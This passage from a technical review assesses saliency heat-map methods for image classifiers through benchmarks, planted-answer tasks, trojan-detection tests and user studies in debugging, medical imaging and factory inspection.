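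Choe and colleagues studied methods for locating objects, not the faithfulness of explanations. These methods learn only from class labels, without bounding boxes, and most try to make CAM's maps cover the whole object instead of its most distinctive part. Published results suggested steady progress. The share of bird photographs with both the right species and an accurate box had risen from 49.4% with CAM to 62.3%, and the same measure on ImageNet from 43.6% to 48.7%.

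However, the methods' developers had used different amounts of information about the objects' locations to choose their settings, and some had tuned those settings on the test images. One important setting is the threshold that turns a heat map into a box. The best threshold depends on the dataset and the network, so a fixed one puts some methods at a disadvantage.

Choe and colleagues gave CAM and five newer methods the same small set of images with known object locations. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and used its best threshold. Under these conditions, none of the five newer methods improved much on CAM. A network trained directly on the known locations in that small set, with only ten images per class on ImageNet, did better than all six methods.

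### Tasks with a planted answer

Overlap is a fair test when researchers know which part of the image the network uses. In the partly blind network on which Grad-CAM failed, for example, the designers knew which region could not affect the output. Researchers can also control what a network learns by designing its training data.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the ten kinds of object appeared equally often in each of the ten kinds of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good method should therefore highlight the dog much more for the object network than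 for the scene network.

Among the heat maps, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks, followed by SmoothGrad. Yang and Kim then trained scene networks on data where a dog appeared in one kind of scene, then two, and so on up to all ten. The dog becomes less useful for telling scenes apart as more kinds of scene include it. Grad-CAM's highlighting of the dog decreased roughly in line with the dog's importance, while Guided Backpropagation kept highlighting the dog's edges.

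In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a photograph barely changed any of the network's outputs. In over 80% of images, most methods still gave that area much more attribution after the dog was added. Only Grad-CAM and plain gradients avoided this in most cases. Methods that multiply by the input are especially prone to this error. Plain gradients did well here but showed little difference between the object and scene networks, so the ranking again depends on the test. All of their tests measure whether a method highlights unimportant features, not whether it misses important ones.

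Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, used simpler images and more complicated rules. Each image was a black square, 64 pixels on a side, that could contain a letter A or B, a large box and a small box at random positions. Under a simple rule, the label was 1 if the large box was present and 0 otherwise. Under one of the complex rules, the label depended on the large box if the small box was present, and on the letter otherwise. The researchers tested the network on new images with every combination of objects and confirmed that it had learned each rule. They counted a map as successful if more than half of its total attribution fell on the objects that mattered.

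With simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects to the image drew attribution away from the relevant one, even though the rule stayed the same. With complex rules, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached the threshold on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. With one exception, no method succeeded on every combination of objects for any complex rule. The integrated gradients maps highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from them which rule the network followed.

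The poor results for plain gradients seem to conflict with Yang and Kim's, but the design of the images probably explains much of the difference. The boxes could appear anywhere, and a gradient map also highlights places where a box would have changed the score, as Shah and colleagues found with their digits. The black background helps methods that multiply by the input, since they give no attribution to pixels with value 0.

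When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method did worse. On the hardest combinations of objects, every method scored far below the threshold, even for simple rules. AlexNet and VGG-16 gave results similar to those of the small network used in the main experiments. Adversarial training improved gradient and SmoothGrad maps for simple rules, but all methods still did worse on complex ones.

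Nobody knows how closely these artificial tasks resemble what ordinary networks do. Yang and Kim say that success on their images does not guarantee correct maps for real ones, but that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Kim and colleagues treat their scores as a rough upper limit on performance in practice. That limit is reasonable for methods that fail on plain images, but less reasonable for plain gradients, which may find random positions harder than the fixed layout of a chest X-ray. Heat maps also cannot show some correct answers. Under the simple rule, an image gets the label 0 because the large box is missing, so there is nothing to highlight.

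### Benchmarks in 2026

Deletion and insertion are still the main tests of faithfulness for new methods. Reviews such as the one by Eshghi and colleagues list many others, including ROAD and scores that combine faithfulness with the simplicity of the map. Gu and colleagues test methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-101 and two versions of CLIP, dividing each image into 64 regions. They report that methods that search for the important regions by running the model on masked images score best, ahead of gradient-based methods and methods that use random masks, such as RISE.

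A greedy search starts with an empty image and repeatedly adds whichever region raises the class score most, until none are left. With 64 regions, that takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the model, far more computation than a gradient map needs. The search also has a built-in advantage on the insertion test, because at each step it maximises the model's score for a partly revealed image, which is almost exactly the height of the insertion curve. Its lead on that test therefore shows that the search works, but is weaker evidence that the model uses those regions on a complete image.

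Gu and colleagues also tested their search method, TRACE, without relying on the curves. They used cases where an image-text model had wrongly answered whether an object was in a picture. TRACE picked a small set of regions to mask, and a single mask corrected 94% of the wrong answers from one model and 96% from another. Masking the chosen regions was therefore enough to change most of these answers, though masking other regions might have changed them too.

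## Whether the maps help people find a model's errors

A map's usefulness has to be tested separately from its correctness. Even with a correct map, an engineer will catch a classifier that relies on a hospital's mark only if they see that the mark is highlighted, realise that it has nothing to do with the disease, and refuse to approve the classifier. An incorrect map can still help, like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary tool that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong. The most informative tests compare people who do a task with the maps to people who do it with something else, such as the predictions alone or similar pictures.

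### Birds in the sky and dogs in the forest

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave a network an obvious fault by pasting every bird in its training pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then distinguished empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds.

They compared the maps from 15 methods with a mask that covered the background and left out the animal. Most maps did respond to the background. For 13 of the methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70, while random noise scored almost zero. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, the two methods that had done best when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained, both scored below 0.08. This may be because squaring concentrates a map on a few pixels, while the mask is evenly bright.

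The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and one kind of map. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
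| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With two of the three methods, the rating fell by two points when the network relied on the background. Most participants explained that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. This is evidence that the maps helped, though opinions varied widely and some people still recommended the faulty network.

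Participants more firmly rejected the other faulty networks, including one whose last layer had random weights. They did so because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on the predictions. They add that this may be specific to dogs, since people who cannot judge the answers themselves might pay more attention to the maps. All the participants saw maps, so the study cannot measure how well people would have done without them.

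The maps were also little help in finding wrong labels in the training data, another common fault. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared maps of the same training picture under its right and wrong labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so an engineer could not have used the maps to pick out the mislabelled pictures.

### Cues that nobody suspects

People can easily notice a bamboo forest behind every dog in a set of pictures. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, in which an engineer must decide whether to approve a network for knee X-rays without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, and added one of three cues to the pictures of one class: a tag, a pattern of stripes or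 a blurred background. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to other pictures switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

The table shows the average SSIM for the tag on hand X-rays, where the networks estimated an age group from the bones.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
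|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged X-ray, compared with a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged X-ray, compared with the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of X-rays without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that an engineer who already suspects the tag can choose an X-ray that has one, draw the map for the suspected class, and see the tag highlighted. But the second row shows that the map might also highlight the tag when the network ignores it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of the sound network matched the tag slightly better than those of the faulty one (0.76 compared with 0.71).

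If her X-rays have no tags, the map has nothing to highlight. The two networks' gradient maps still differed in that case, as the low scores in the third row show. However, Woerl and colleagues found large differences between the gradient maps of equally good networks, so she could not conclude from a difference alone that one of them was faulty. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

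They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated a dog-breed classifier on the same five-point scale, and only some of them learned beforehand that it might rely on a spurious cue. They saw the predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, or *TCAV*, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, such as stripes. These are the median ratings:

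| Participants saw | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty network without a warning, and only the TCAV group did with one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the tools are ineffective against unknown cues. That is fair if the question is whether people would have stopped the classifier, but the SmoothGrad maps did raise some doubt, though not enough for a rejection. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated the sound and faulty networks equally, while people with SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty one a point lower than the sound one.

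Maps have exposed faults in other cases. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on pictures of wolves in snow, then used LIME to show that it recognised the wolves by the snow behind them. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles in the network that confused female doctors with nurses. In both cases the cue was visible in the pictures and obviously irrelevant to the task. Real faults can be less visible. The 2022 paper cites a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner, which may not appear at any particular place in the image.

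Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity scores behind these results are hard to interpret. They made a perfect heat map for a network that relied on a stripe, and another map of pure noise. On the score used in the first row of the hand X-ray table, the perfect map got 1.000 and the noise map got 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity near zero between two noise images, so the score apparently depends heavily on the images and on how researchers set it up.

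Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a second network. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound classifiers on simple computer-drawn shapes. They used integrated gradients maps from 70 classifiers of each kind to train the second network to tell whether a map came from a faulty classifier, then tested it on maps from the remaining 60 classifiers. It was right 72% to 83% of the time for flat shapes, depending on the cue, and at least 98% of the time for three-dimensional ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

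The second network beat guessing even on pictures that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. On those pictures it was right 59% to 69% of the time for flat shapes and at least 98% of the time for three-dimensional ones, though Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps for the three-dimensional shapes that would have alerted a person. The maps therefore contain more information about faults than people can use. But the second network had learned from 70 classifiers with exactly the same fault, and an engineer facing an unknown cue would not have such a set to learn from.

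Better maps might also help people find a model's errors. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) tested a model with a known spurious cue and judged a smoothed and squared variant of integrated gradients the most promising for helping users find it. That judgement rests on faithfulness and similarity scores, and the 2020 study found that such scores do not guarantee that people will make the right decision.

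### Hidden triggers

Engineers care most about finding faults they do not already know about. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that interpretability tools have found few of these, and that researchers have mostly tested the tools in improvised ways rather than on standard debugging tasks. Part of the problem, according to the paper, is that a heat map explains how a network handles a picture the user already has. If none of the hospital's test X-rays shows the mark, no map will reveal it. If many do, the engineer could simply compare predictions for X-rays with and without it.

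They tested the maps on *trojans*, which are hidden rules that someone plants in a network by altering its training data. For one trojan, they pasted a smiley emoji into some of the training pictures and changed those pictures' labels to "bullfrog". The trained network then classified 95.8% of test pictures with the emoji as bullfrogs. Three other patches worked about as well. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test would not have revealed the trojans.

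The task was easy in one respect, because every picture contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues used 16 methods to draw maps for 100 such pictures on two networks, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and measured how well each map correlated with the area the patch covered. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did modestly better than it on average, but most gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, did not.

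Occlusion suits this task because covering the emoji immediately removes the reason for the answer "bullfrog". The researchers warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large features and combinations of features. Their list of methods does not include plain Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

The scoring was also strict. The patch measured 64 by 64 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, or about 8% of the area, and a map had to fill the whole patch to get full marks. If a map marked a twentieth of the patch and nothing else, its correlation would be only

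$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times (1 - 0.082)}{1 - 0.05 \times 0.082}} \approx 0.21$$

although it would show an engineer exactly where to look. No people took part in this experiment, so it does not measure how many of them would have spotted the emoji.

A second experiment did involve people. It tested *feature synthesis* tools, which don't need images containing the trigger. Most of them generate new images that push the network toward a chosen class, in the hope that the trigger will appear. A thousand participants viewed these images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and participants were right no more than 50% of the time overall with any single tool. Casper and colleagues say that feature synthesis achieves more than heat maps while needing less. It does need less, but they scored the maps by correlation and the synthesis tools by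 people's answers, so the results do not show which would help an engineer more.

Casper and colleagues caution that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, which may make them easier to find than ordinary faults, and that the four patches in their benchmark cannot represent everything that goes wrong in practice. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which followed up the benchmark, calls finding trojans a basic sanity check. The organisers added four secret triggers for contestants to discover by any means. One of them made the network label some pictures containing a spoon as lawn mowers.

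A map can suggest which of the huge number of possible comparisons in a dataset to make, as Grad-CAM did with the doctor and nurse pictures. This is a reasonable reply to the broader argument that engineers could just study the data. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that attributions have helped people find text that fools language models, by guiding small changes to an existing example. Still, anyone who recommends heat maps as a debugging tool has to answer their challenge by showing that engineers learn more with the maps than they could from the same pictures alone.

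### Maps compared with similar pictures

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared two ways of explaining a classifier's individual predictions. People used the classifier's help to identify objects in ImageNet photographs and to tell dog breeds apart, working with both natural pictures and ones altered to fool the network. Some people saw heat maps, and others saw the training pictures most similar to the one they were judging.

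Overall, the maps were no more effective than the similar pictures. On dog breeds, the harder task, people with heat maps did worse than the classifier alone. The maps may not explain all of that gap, because a person who knows little about dogs can lower a good classifier's accuracy by overruling it, with or without a map. Still, the comparison with the classifier alone is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to add a human check with heat maps.

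Nguyen and colleagues also found that the usual automatic scores for heat maps correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier performed together. A method can therefore score highest on a benchmark and still help its users little.

Adebayo and colleagues (2020) cite a user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its answers for new pictures. They also cite two other studies that cast doubt on whether such maps help people with wrong predictions or improve their performance.

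### Medical images

Pathologists know far better than laypeople what the evidence for a disease should look like, so they might find a heat map more useful. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) worked with a network that detects prostate cancer in microscope slides. Earlier research had found that the network's occlusion maps highlighted the tissue patterns that pathologists use. But mapping a single slide took 30 to 90 minutes, too slow for developers who wanted repeated feedback from a pathologist.

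The researchers used 87 biopsies from ten patients to look for a method faster than occlusion. On one test slide, occlusion took 27 minutes, HiResCAM took just over two and CAM took one. CAM, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM also beat occlusion on the removal test ROAD, while LRP did worse. Removal tests tend to favour smooth maps, so these results are stronger evidence about speed than about faithfulness.

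One experienced pathologist then examined the CAM and HiResCAM maps for all 87 biopsies, without seeing the occlusion maps. He judged that both methods picked out the known cancer patterns and that CAM also marked patterns of healthy tissue. HiResCAM was more sensitive to two of the cancer patterns but produced many more false positives. Krebs and colleagues nevertheless chose HiResCAM, partly because its maps agreed best with the occlusion maps. Their own version of HiResCAM cut the time for all 87 biopsies from 3.3 days to two hours.

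This is a practical success for the people developing the network. It does not show that the maps would help a pathologist catch the network's mistakes, because the network classified every slide in the test set correctly. The researchers also did not compare diagnoses made with and without the maps.

Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, went further and turned heat maps into written reports. They used 4,834 brain scans with three kinds of tumour. Their best network named the right kind 96% of the time. They converted its heat maps into outlines of the tumour and compared these with the true outlines by the *Dice score*:

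$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Here $A$ is the area from the heat map, $B$ is the true area, and the bars mean the number of pixels in an area. If the two areas are the same size, the score is the share of each that overlaps the other. Grad-CAM scored 0.248, Score-CAM 0.236 and Grad-CAM++ 0.384.

Those scores are inflated. For every scan, the program tried many brightness thresholds and kept the one that best matched the true outline, which nobody has for a new patient. The researchers had also trained the network to outline tumours as a second task. A poor overlap does not prove that the maps misrepresent the network, but it matters here because the program used the maps' outlines to locate the tumour. It looked up which brain regions they covered, and a language model then described how a tumour there might affect the patient and suggested treatments.

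Nguezet and colleagues scored the reports on vocabulary, readability and coherence, but acknowledge that radiologists have not yet assessed them. A fluent report could be riskier than the heat map it is based on, because a doctor can see that a blurry patch is approximate but can't tell this from a sentence that places 64% of a tumour in a named brain region.

Innani and colleagues, who reviewed more than 100 pathology studies, recommend heat maps as a first check of whether a network is using tissue or something irrelevant, such as a pen mark or a fold. They consider the maps insufficient for clinical use or regulatory approval. They would also verify a network by altering the highlighted region to see if the prediction changes, testing whether the network responds to concepts that pathologists recognise, and repeating the analysis with slides from other hospitals. They found few studies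 that did all three. They also advise showing at least one gradient-based map alongside one made by altering the image, and reporting where the two differ.

Not everyone thinks doctors need explanations. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered accuracy and performance on new patients essential for AI-based biomarkers but only recommended explanations. They also cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that current explanation methods often offer false hope in decisions about individual patients. Innani and colleagues themselves think explanations can build trust, especially when a tool is new or the stakes are high, but are not always required.

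According to the review, neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor the rules for the European CE mark specify what evidence of explainability is enough, so developers do not know whether a heat map would count. Innani and colleagues propose matching the evidence to the risk. A heat map might be enough for a tool that only sorts slides before a pathologist reads them, while a high-risk tool would need several methods and tests across hospitals.

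### Flagging missed defects in a factory

A program can also use a heat map to flag possible errors without a person having to interpret the map. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* with a network that looks for surface defects in photographs of electrical parts. The serious error in this task is passing a defective part as good, often with high confidence.

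Their method compares Grad-CAM with *FullGrad*, which combines gradients from all the network's layers. On these pictures, the FullGrad map was almost the same whichever class it explained, and it tended to mark anything that stood out from the background. The Grad-CAM maps for "defect" and "no defect" marked different areas. The program turns each map into a plain area and computes

$$\Delta\text{IoU} = \text{IoU}(G_{\text{defect}}, F) - \text{IoU}(G_{\text{no defect}}, F)$$

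where $G$ is an area from Grad-CAM, $F$ is the area from FullGrad, and IoU (intersection over union) is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A high value means that what stands out in the picture is also what the network associates with defects. If the network has passed such a part, the program flags it for inspection. The threshold was 0.2.

The larger of two test sets had 110 defective parts and 894 good ones. An ordinary network passed 19 of the defective parts, and a network with an added attention module passed 14. For comparison, the researchers also flagged parts that the ordinary network had passed with less than 95% confidence. In another version of their own method, they first altered each picture slightly to bring out anything that looked like a defect.

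| Network and check | Missed defects flagged | Good parts flagged | Defective share of flagged parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 | 13% |
| Ordinary, maps | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 | 14% |
| Ordinary, maps of altered pictures | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 | 4% |
| With attention, maps | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 | 8% |
| With attention, maps of altered pictures | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 | 2% |

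The maps caught five times as many missed defects as the confidence check, but they also flagged about five times as many parts, so a flagged part was about equally likely to be defective under either check. A stricter confidence threshold would also have flagged more parts and might have caught more defects, but Dong and colleagues report only one threshold. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that the maps are the better check.

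As the last row shows, the program had to flag 645 of the 895 parts that the network had passed, or 72%, to catch all 14 missed defects. An inspector who picked 645 of those 895 parts at random would have found about 10 of the defects.
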